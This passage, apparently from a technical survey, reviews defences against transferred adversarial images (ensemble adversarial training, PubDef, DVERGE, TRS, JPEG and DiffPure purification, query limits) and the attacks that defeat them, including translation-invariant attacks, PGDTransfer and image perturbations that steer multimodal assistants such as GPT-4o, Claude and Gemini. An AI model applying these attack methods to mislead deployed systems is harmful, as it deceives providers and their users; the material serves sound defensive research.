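The worst transfer attack made the ordinary Inception-ResNet misclassify about 31% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Single-step adversarial training cut that to 18%, and the ensemble version cut it to 9%, with very little loss of clean accuracy.

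Both networks with single-step adversarial training made more errors on transferred examples than under the white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. The developers measured the masking directly by comparing the loss from one gradient step with the highest loss a strong attack could find. On Inception v3, the ratio was 19% after ordinary training and 7% after single-step adversarial training. Ensemble training raised it to 13% with two source models and 18% with three.

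The method reduced some of the protection against white-box attacks. Adding a third source model lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 percentage points but raised the one-step white-box error by 13.3 points, because the network trained on fewer adversarial examples made on itself. Stronger white-box attacks caused more errors. One that takes a small random step before the gradient step fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on 64.8% of images, and it fooled the ensemble-trained versions about as often.

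### Newer attacks on ensemble-trained networks

The 20 transfer attacks were a fairly easy test. The strongest were single-step attacks, because the iterative attacks of the time transferred poorly. All the held-out surrogates were undefended. The developers also used one ensemble-trained network to attack another and found no weakness, but they used the same generation of attacks. They proved a bound on the errors a future attack can cause, which is useful only if that attack resembles the ones used in training.

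A public competition in 2017 tested the defence harder. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy under attack, though the images had been chosen to be easy. Its developers then released it, and most entries in the final round built on it. One of these, which randomly perturbed each image before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted. The overall winner, which used a denoiser, had a much higher average accuracy but fell to 11.8% on some attacks.

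Later methods, including translation-invariant attacks, fooled ensemble-trained networks far more often. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports success rates of 86% to 95% for three newer attacks on a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. That defence is probably the competition's second-placed entry, which ran on the released network. The surrogates were four ordinary networks, two of them with the same architectures as the defence's source models, so the attackers needed only a better way of using familiar kinds of surrogate.

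### PubDef and its attacker

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defence against a more limited attacker. This attacker can download every public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but can't train or fine-tune a model, perhaps because no suitable training data are public. The attacker can also send adversarial images to the target, but can't refine them through repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues leave attacks outside these limits to measures such as secret parameters, rate limits and monitoring.

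Under these limits, each attack pairs one public model with one attack method, so the attacker has a finite list of options. This lets the researchers treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a pair and the defender picks a model.

In their first version, the defender trains a separate network against each attack and chooses among them at random. With four public models and PGD as the only method, the best random mixture for each side gave the defender 73.0% accuracy. In the second version, the defender trains one network on all the attacks at once, minimising

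loss(x) + Σᵢ πᵢ · loss(xᵢ)

Here x is the clean image, xᵢ is the version made by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives that attack. No known method efficiently finds the best strategies for this game. But when the researchers gave all four attacks equal weight, the network's accuracy against each was between 90.4% and 96.3%.

PubDef is this second approach with a careful choice of source models. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a source model was trained mattered most, so they took one model of each type:

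- ordinary training;
- adversarial training with a limit on each pixel;
- adversarial training with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation;
- training to withstand corruptions such as noise.

The researchers used only three public models for ImageNet, because suitable ones of the third type were hard to find. On CIFAR-10, training against all 24 public models in their collection instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. The adversarial examples don't change during training, so the provider can make them all in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 passes through the training data take about half as long as with ordinary adversarial training.

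*CARE* (2024), which studies security applications and is unrelated to the CLIP encoder of the same name, also found that varied sources help. Training on examples transferred from one simple network stopped 80% of attacks, and training on examples from an ensemble stopped more than 95%.

### The test with 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack methods on 24 public models, half of them with ordinary training and half with some form of robust training. They then scored each defence by its accuracy under the most successful of the 264 attacks. These are the ImageNet results:

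| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% | 43% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 20% |

The paper also reports that PubDef's accuracy under attack was 62.3% with a slightly different training loss. With either loss, PubDef reduces clean accuracy by less than two percentage points, much less than adversarial training does.

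The comparison under attack is less convincing. The adversarially trained model is a public ResNet-50 that also appears to be among the 24 surrogates. Unless the researchers excluded that surrogate when attacking this model, its 36.2% accuracy comes from a white-box attack. A later paper, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), suggests that it does. It tested 17 defended ImageNet models at 4/255, the budget PubDef's developers used, and never used a surrogate against itself. The strongest attack reduced these models' correct answers by only about 11% on average. An overlap with the surrogates could also explain why the undefended network got nothing right.

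The 36.2% figure may still be realistic for a provider that deploys a public model unchanged, because an attacker can download the same model. A provider that trains its own robust model should do better.

The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem, because the adversarially trained model is not among the surrogates. That model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 68.8%, a loss of 19% of its correct answers. PubDef's fell from 96.1% to 88.6%, a loss of 8%. So PubDef still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the ImageNet table.

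All these figures measure accuracy against an attacker who uses the same attack on every image. Accuracy would be lower against an attacker who can send several versions of each image, because only one version has to be misclassified.

### Attackers who break PubDef's assumptions

PubDef performed well against attacks that used public models and methods it had not trained on. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.6% against the attacks used in training to 63.0% against the strongest of the others, and on CIFAR-10 it fell by only 1.7 percentage points. However, the test was not completely independent, because the researchers had checked the defence against attacks from every public model in the collection when choosing the source models, and on ImageNet they swapped one source model as a result.

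The defence is weaker against attacks made on a public model whose type of training was not represented among its source models. On CIFAR-10, leaving the source model trained against corruptions out of the defence's training cut accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 56.9%. Leaving out the one trained with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation cut it to 60.1%. Both figures are below the 68.8% of ordinary adversarial training, so a provider would have to keep watching for new kinds of public model.

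The researchers think PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible changes. Perturbations made on different models for the same image, under a per-pixel limit, had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero. The average between ordinary models was only 0.04, so this similarity does not explain why training against one ordinary model protects against the others.

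Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence, but they did not test this. Their assumption that attackers will not do so is their least secure. The training data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the code for PubDef are public, so an attacker could train a close copy of the defended model for tasks like these. A commercial service with private data is better protected, though the 2016 attacks showed that attackers who lack training labels can use the labels the service returns.

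Forbidding any fine-tuning also rules out strong attacks such as LGV, which trains its surrogates further and is not among PubDef's 11 methods. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried attacking several public models at once, but this worked no better than attacking the best single surrogate. They did not study image changes that exceed the per-pixel limit, such as rotations.

PubDef is weak against an attacker who can send many queries. These are the accuracies under the query-based attack Square:

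| Defence | ImageNet, 100 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 57.6% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 55.1% | 32.3% | 8.8% |

Adding random noise as a further defence raised PubDef's CIFAR-10 result to 79.8%, about the same as adversarial training with the same noise. It also reduced PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removes much of its main advantage. A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%.

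*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the de facto standard against black-box attacks. The tests on PubDef suggest that this is partly because adversarial training depends less on guessing what the attacker can do, although it lowers clean accuracy more than PubDef does.

### Ensembles whose members fail differently

A provider can also run several networks and average their answers, but this helps little if the networks share weaknesses. In tests in *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an ensemble of eight ordinary networks classified no CIFAR-10 images correctly under transfer attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The paper's defence, also called DVERGE, leaves each network fragile but trains the networks to have different weaknesses.

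Suppose the ensemble has networks A and B, and the training data include pictures of a ship and a dog. DVERGE changes the ship picture, within a set limit, until the signals inside A resemble those for the dog. A person still sees a ship, but A will probably label it a dog, because the change contains the non-robust features that A associates with dogs. DVERGE then trains B to label the altered picture "ship", which pushes B to rely on different features. The networks take turns as the source of altered pictures, so the source models keep changing along with the defence.

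In an ensemble of three models, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another. With two earlier methods of promoting diversity, the rate was above 60% for at least some pairs of models.

An outside attacker has to fool the ensemble as a whole, and how hard that is depends on the surrogate model. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ensembles of eight at a perturbation budget of 0.03. In the transfer tests, Yang and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 adversarial versions of it correctly.

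| Training | Clean images | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates with the same defence | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not reported | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 76.8% | not reported | 40.8% |

An attacker who copied DVERGE's training method cut its accuracy by half. Adversarial training did better than DVERGE at this budget even against ordinary surrogates, though DVERGE was more accurate at a budget of 0.01 (85.2% to 78.2%).

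*TRS* (2021) tackles the same problem through the gradients. The formula from Demontis and colleagues predicts no transfer between two models whose gradients are at right angles, but it assumes that the loss is locally linear. If the loss curves sharply, a step that starts out harmless for the second model can still lead to an error a little further away. TRS therefore adds two penalties for each pair of networks:

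λₐ · |cos θ| + λ_b · (largest combined length of the two gradients near the image)

The first penalty makes the networks' gradients point in unrelated directions, and the second makes both networks smoother. Under a white-box PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.01, TRS, which uses both penalties, had 50.5% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE and 0% for an ensemble trained with the first penalty alone. Separating the gradients was therefore not enough, although white-box accuracy does not show how much the smoothness helps against transferred attacks.

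Both ensembles did poorly in Sitawarin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, which included robust surrogates:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

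Yang and colleagues found that combining DVERGE with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone, but in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests the combination did worse, probably because the baselines differed. Yang and colleagues used small networks they trained themselves, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues used the best public model with the same architecture as PubDef.

The ensembles also protect only as a group. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that none of the individual networks in DVERGE or TRS ensembles was robust. Sending each image to one network chosen at random would save computation, but an attack designed for such systems did far more damage than a standard one. Too much diversity can also make an ensemble fit adversarial examples less well, according to *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024).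 *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes newer methods, such as LAFED and FASTEN, that are designed to strike a better balance.

### Surrogates that match the defence

DVERGE's fall from 65.0% to 32.0% is part of a wider pattern. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks using 181 models, about half of them defended models from RobustBench and the rest undefended. The table shows average error rates on the defended targets, using the strongest attack for each kind of surrogate:

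| Dataset and budget | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.3% | 16.9% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 28.3% | 32.0% | 36.5% |

On CIFAR-10, tests that use only undefended surrogates would miss almost three-quarters of the added errors. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference, so an attacker does not need the most robust one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks also transfer within other families of defence, including purifiers and multimodal models with robust vision encoders.

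If matching helps, a provider might benefit from hiding whether it has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as another game, in which the provider chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate. When the provider revealed its choice, the attacker's success rose by only 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet and did not rise on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the effect is tiny because attackers who expect a defence will usually pick a defended surrogate anyway.

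Their game covers only the fact that a defence exists. A provider that named PubDef and listed its source models would reveal much more, because attackers could then look for a public model whose type of training isn't on the list.

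## Cleaning the input before the model sees it

Adversarial training, PubDef and DVERGE all require the provider to train new models. Input preprocessing leaves the model unchanged and alters every incoming image to try to remove any perturbation. A provider can put the same step in front of any model, including one that someone else trained, and can replace it at any time.

It is difficult to remove the perturbation while keeping everything the model needs. These defences have also tended to rely on the attacker not expecting any preprocessing.

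### The main kinds of preprocessing

- Rounding reduces the number of values a pixel can take, so many small changes disappear.
- JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely.
- Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. A median filter uses the middle value instead.
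- Random resizing changes the size of the image by an unpredictable amount and pads it with a blank border.
- A learned denoiser is a neural network that has practised undoing perturbations on known examples.
- Diffusion purification adds random noise to drown the perturbation, then removes the noise with a generative model. DiffPure is the best-known version.

The last two are forms of purification. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that researchers turned to preprocessing because most perturbations look like fine, high-frequency noise. They add in a footnote that this may partly reflect how human eyesight works. Blurring a perturbation often leaves a good deal of gradual, low-frequency variation.

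### Rounding and blurring in small numbers

Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the provider then rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel at 50 becomes 54, and both values round to 64, so the change disappears. A pixel at 46 becomes 50, but 46 rounds to 32 and 50 rounds to 64, so the change grows from 4 to 32.

A shift of 4 crosses a rounding border for only 4 of every 32 starting values, or one pixel in eight if the values are evenly spread. Rounding moves each of those pixels by 32 and erases the shift in the rest, so the average shift is still 4. In a linear model, the attack would therefore move the score as far on average as it would without rounding.

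Rounding works better against an attack that only just succeeds. The method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and Kurakin and colleagues note that storing the result as an 8-bit image can sometimes undo the attack. An attacker can avoid this by making the perturbation slightly larger than necessary.

Blurring depends on the pattern of the perturbation. Take a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it, and two perturbations that both change every pixel by 4:

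| Perturbation | Changes inside one 3×3 square | Change after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | five of +4 and four of −4 | (20 − 16) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Smooth | nine of +4 | 36 ÷ 9 = 4 |

The filter removes 89% of the checkerboard and none of the smooth shift, although both have the same ε. If the perturbation consists of large patches, some brighter and some darker, the filter weakens it only along the edges between patches. JPEG compression also preserves coarse patterns better than fine ones.

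An attacker who expects blurring should therefore make smoother perturbations. The provider could respond with a stronger blur, but that would also degrade the coarse shapes the model uses to recognise objects.

### The 2017 competition

The best early evidence for preprocessing came from the same 2017 competition that tested ensemble adversarial training. Google Brain ran it for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and teams submitted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs and tested every defence on the resulting images, so an attack could not adapt to any one defence and had to produce images that would work on all of them.

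*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that its denoiser placed first among 107 teams, against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. A standard denoiser learns to restore the original pixels, but small remaining errors can still mislead a classifier. The winning team instead trained its denoiser to make the classifier's output on the cleaned image match its output on the original. They did this separately for four classifiers, using examples from 14 kinds of attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and averaged the four sets of scores.

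Another successful entry randomly resized and padded each image, then averaged its network's answers over 30 random patterns. In separate tests, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) found that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels on each side was enough to prevent most of the transfer. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts them slightly, which probably disrupts a perturbation whose details must line up with the network's.

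*CAAD 2018* (2018) reports that both defences later failed against white-box attacks, but that the competition had shown them to be robust to "existing transfer attacks". The competition tested them only against images that attackers had made for a field of unknown defences, mostly with methods that worked well between ordinary networks.

The scoring also favoured defences that did well on average. A defence earned a point for every image it classified correctly, across all the attacks. With 156 attacks of equal size, an attack that always succeeded would lower a defence's score by only 0.6 percentage points, but a real attacker would choose that attack. The winning denoiser itself did very badly against some attacks.

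Kurakin and colleagues considered a competition a much better test of a defence than one run by its own designers, because independent teams were trying to break the defence. They also warned that a defence can do well against every attack prepared in advance and still fail against a new one.

### Translation-invariant attacks

Dong, Pang and colleagues introduced that new attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). To find out why several defences resisted examples that transferred easily between ordinary networks, they mapped which parts of a picture each model relied on. Three ordinary networks relied on similar regions, and four defended ones on different regions. A perturbation made on a single ordinary network fits that network's regions too closely to work on the defended models.

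Their solution was to make one perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. The attacker maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ · loss(image shifted by i pixels across and j pixels down)

where the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts, or all equal in the simplest version. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, there are 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. However, a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to an object that has moved by a few pixels. The gradient for a shifted copy is therefore roughly the original gradient, and the attacker only has to shift it back to line up with the unshifted image. Adding up all these shifted gradients amounts to blurring one gradient:

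x* = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓ loss)

W is the grid of weights, and the star replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of neighbouring values. With equal weights and shifts of one pixel, W is the 3×3 average from the example above. The attack takes about as much computation as the ordinary fast gradient sign method, and an attacker can add the same blur to iterative methods.

Because the attacker blurs the gradient before taking its sign, every pixel still changes by the full ε. Neighbouring pixels share most of the values in their averages, so they usually move in the same direction, and the perturbation forms patches instead of fine grain. Dong and colleagues explain their attack in terms of the regions that models rely on, but the blurring example gives a second reason to expect it to beat preprocessing, because patches survive filters that remove a checkerboard.

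Their best version fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, using only transfer. The test used 1,000 images from the competition. The average covers more than preprocessing, because the eight defences included three ensemble-trained networks as well as the winning denoiser. The researchers did not need any defence's parameters or answers. They only needed to know how defences of this kind tend to differ from ordinary networks.

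### JPEG compression and an attacker who expects it

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) perturbed pictures so that a multimodal assistant would answer questions about them sensibly but with a slant the attacker had chosen, such as a positive or negative tone. They then tested three simple kinds of preprocessing on MiniGPT-4, an open model. The tests used a white-box attack with a large budget of 32/255, so they are not evidence about transfer, but they do compare an attacker who ignores preprocessing with one who tries to allow for it.

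The defence-blind attack spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. For the defence-aware version, the researchers used a moving patch, which is visible to a person. The table gives the share of answers with the chosen tone:

| Preprocessing | Positive, faint perturbation | Negative, faint perturbation | Positive, visible patch | Negative, visible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
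| JPEG | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

Clean images produced positive answers 18% of the time and negative answers 16% of the time. JPEG compression therefore removed nearly all of the faint perturbation's effect but did little against the patch.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the attacker's knowledge matters, because the patch version changed the kind of perturbation as well as the attacker's plan. A person would also notice the patch, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to design an inconspicuous attack that survives preprocessing. They write that all three defences blocked the faint perturbation, but in their own results Gaussian noise left the negative attack unchanged and made the positive one more successful.

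Preprocessing can also help detect an attack. Zhang and colleagues compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of altered copies, such as a compressed or flipped version. In MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for clean images and 0.605 for perturbed ones, a gap that a provider might be able to use. In LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the ranges overlapped. Like the other defences, detection depends on the attacker not knowing about it, since Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it and the classifier together.

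### How DiffPure works

DiffPure held up better than JPEG in that test, even against the patch. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced it as a way to use diffusion models, the type of generative model behind many image generators. These models learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure starts from the incoming image instead of pure noise:

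1. Add a chosen amount of random noise to the image.
2. Remove the noise in small steps with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step computes

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the provider adds more noise. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.8. A perturbation of 4/255 is then worth about 0.03, and the typical size of the noise is 0.45, roughly 16 times the size of the perturbation. The diffusion model has to guess what lay underneath, and it has learned from ordinary pictures, so it should fill in ordinary details and not the attacker's.

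Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes the content of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and adversarial images, taken as groups, become steadily harder to tell apart as noise increases. They also derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, which grows with the noise. Neither result guarantees that the classifier will give the right answer.

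They tested DiffPure on ImageNet with AutoAttack at 4/255, using gradients computed through the whole purification process and averaged over 20 random runs. The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained model they list for each architecture. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Classifier | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 64.0% | 37.9% |
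| ResNet-50 | DiffPure | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial training | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.6% | 43.2% |

DiffPure was more accurate in both columns. It also handled different kinds of attack better, because it isn't trained against a particular kind of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against changes to pixel values got 4.8% of images right when the attack moved pixels instead. An ordinary network with DiffPure got 55.0% right.

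However, when they removed the noise with a deterministic method, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Much of the measured robustness therefore came from randomness. The randomness may have made the classifier's errors rarer, or only harder for the attack to find, as in the stochastic defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

DiffPure is also too slow for tasks that need an immediate answer, and it handles changes in colour badly. Zhang and colleagues add that it relies on incoming images resembling the diffusion model's training data. A provider whose customers upload receipts, charts and screenshots might need to train a new diffusion model.

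### Making examples through another purifier

If purifiers remove different things, an attacker who prepares for one should gain little against another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested this with eight purifiers: two blurring filters, JPEG at a very low quality of 20, and five diffusion methods including DiffPure. The attacker had access to none of them and instead used a surrogate made of DDIM, a diffusion purifier that needs only three denoising steps, followed by an ordinary ResNet-50.

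Their attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD applied to the purifier and the classifier together. At each of 40 steps, it

1. sends the current image through the surrogate purifier five times, with different random noise each time;
2. averages the classifier's loss over the five results;
3. moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises that average, without exceeding the budget.

This finds a perturbation that still works after purification. The table gives each purifier's clean accuracy and the success rates of two attacks at 4/255. The defence-blind attack runs PGD on the classifier alone.

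| Purifier in front of the target | Clean accuracy | Defence-blind PGD | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 89.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
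| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average | 93.5% | 25.7% | 80.4% |

The averages include the row with no purifier. When that row is excluded, PGDTransfer succeeded 79.5% of the time and defence-blind PGD 16.5%. The purified systems misclassified 7.3% of the images without any attack, so the defence-blind attack added only about nine percentage points of errors, and only about one point against DiffPure. Testing these purifiers only with that attack would have made them look excellent.

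The attack's success depended heavily on the surrogate purifier. Examples made through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time and JPEG 35.8%. A weak purifier leaves many kinds of perturbation intact, so the attack can rely on some that a stronger purifier will remove. With DDIM as the surrogate, the attack has to use perturbations that survive strong purification, and these usually survive weak purification too.

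The shortcut that Athalye and colleagues used against shattered gradients also worked less well, fooling DiffPure only 15.8% of the time. Here it computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation for a filter, but a diffusion model alters even a clean image considerably.

The researchers looked for a common cause by adding random changes to images and recording which pixels of the purified output still depended on them. These sensitive areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers. Choosing a purifier at random for each image would therefore probably add little protection, since one adversarial image can often get past several.

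In this test, larger budgets let PGDTransfer succeed against the eight purifiers 98.7% of the time on average at 8/255 and every time at 16/255. A targeted version at 16/255 produced the chosen wrong label between 62.0% and 96.6% of the time. General damage to the image might explain some of the untargeted errors, but not these targeted results. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

The results also cast doubt on the original test of DiffPure. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 lost about 40% of its correct answers. Under PGDTransfer, at the same budget and apparently the same noise setting, it lost about 62%. The two tests used different images. But when a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box one, as it did with thermometer encoding, the white-box attack was probably too weak.

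However, PGDTransfer had an advantage that few attackers of a hosted model would have. Every purifier, including the surrogate, was paired with the same ResNet-50, so the attacker effectively had the target's classifier. The paper justifies this as a way to isolate the purifier's effect, and notes that sharing the classifier did not guarantee success, since examples made through the mean filter mostly failed against diffusion methods. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves open how often an attack would work if both the purifier and the classifier were different.

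The rate could be much lower, since plain PGD rarely transferred between different ordinary classifiers at 4/255, even without a purifier. The 80.4% figure is most relevant to a provider that relies on a purifier alone to protect a public model.

### The same test on robust models

*Shared Vulnerabilities* ran similar tests on four adversarially trained classifiers and on three robust CLIP vision encoders inside LLaVA (TeCoA, FARE and SimCLIP). The next table gives average success rates for plain PGD when the surrogate and target were different members of the same family. The row for purifiers leaves out the undefended classifier.

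| Family | Transfer at 4/255 | Transfer at 16/255 | White-box at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifiers | 79.5% | 100% | not reported |
| Robust classifiers | 5.8% | 37.2% | 30.2% |
| Robust vision encoders | 8.2% | 30.7% | 13.5% |

The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, describes the purifiers much better than the classifiers. At 4/255, transfer between robust classifiers ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%, depending on the pair. OPS averaged 5.9%, no better than PGD. At 16/255 it reached 48.5%, so these models are also less robust to larger perturbations.

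The robust encoders had more weaknesses in common. Examples made on FARE changed a correct answer to a wrong one 11.6% of the time when LLaVA used SimCLIP, nearly as often as a white-box attack on SimCLIP (12.8%). Examples made on the ordinary CLIP encoder worked on the robust ones only 0.0% to 0.6% of the time. An attacker would therefore have to anticipate the robust encoder, as with the purifiers.

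Like the purifier tests, the encoder tests do not show how often an attack would transfer to a different assistant, because LLaVA's language model and the part that connects it to the encoder stayed the same throughout.

### JPEG and DiffPure in front of commercial assistants

Tests on commercial assistants avoid the problem of a shared classifier, because the attacker has no part of the target. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed JPEG compression and DiffPure in front of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, all older assistants by the time the paper appeared. Each targeted attack tried to make the assistant describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen. The strongest was the paper's own M-Attack-V2, which computes its perturbations on a group of public CLIP encoders with a budget of 16/255.

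They set JPEG to quality 75, a much milder setting than the 20 in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, and ran DiffPure with a smaller and a larger amount of noise (t = 25 and t = 75). The table shows success rates for M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor, M-Attack:

| Preprocessing | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | M-Attack-V2 | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
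| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack | 91% | 34% | 76% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack-V2 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack | 43% | 10% | 32% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | M-Attack | 4% | 2% | 5% |

JPEG compression made little difference to M-Attack-V2 on GPT-4o or Claude. The drop on Gemini, from 97% to 82%, is unlikely to be due to chance in a test of about 100 images. But the undefended figures come from a separate experiment on models listed as Claude 3.7 extended and Gemini 2.5-Pro, so the model versions may differ.

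DiffPure was much more effective. Even the smaller amount of noise cut M-Attack-V2's success on Claude from 67% to 20%, and the larger amount nearly stopped it on all three assistants. The paper reports that DiffPure lowered success for every attack, but this is clear only for the two in the table. The other three already succeeded at most 10% of the time with JPEG, so their success rates could not fall much further.

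The larger amount of noise may degrade clean images too much for ordinary use. Zhao, Li and colleagues say that at t = 75 purification comes close to regenerating the image, and they do not report how well the assistants handled clean images after this treatment. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, DiffPure kept 95.2% of a classifier's correct answers, apparently with even more noise. But naming the main object in a photograph is easier than reading a receipt or a chart, which customers also ask assistants to do.

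The researchers added these defences themselves, so the results do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google recompresses or purifies customers' images. As in the PuriDefense test, any preprocessing by the providers applied to every row, including the one marked "None". Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that their perturbed images had little effect on GPT-4o, and suggested unknown preprocessing as one possible reason. M-Attack-V2, a better attack, succeeded 99% of the time, so if the version it attacked had such preprocessing, that did not stop it.

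All the attacks in the table also ignored the defence, since M-Attack-V2 makes its perturbations on encoders without a purifier in front of them. The rates of 6% to 8% therefore apply to an attacker who does not expect purification. An attacker who expects it could add a public purifier to the surrogates, as PGDTransfer does, but Zhao, Li and colleagues did not try this.

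## Limiting queries and answers

A provider can also leave the model and the images alone and restrict what customers may ask and what they get back. These measures obstruct different steps of an attack:

| Measure | Step it obstructs | Effect on one image made on a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret parameters | Computing the target's gradient | None |
| Labels without scores | Measuring whether a small change helped | None |
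| Altered scores | Training a surrogate on the scores | None |
| Rate limits | Sending many queries quickly | None |
| Detection of suspicious series | Finishing a long run of queries | None |
| Refusal of odd inputs | Getting a wrong label for the finished image | May stop it |

### One query or thousands

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers must first send the target hundreds or thousands of images. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used between 800 and 6,400. An attacker who makes the adversarial image using a public model may send only the finished image, so the provider has no series of queries to detect. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this "one-shot" transfer, because the attacker gets no feedback for improving the image.

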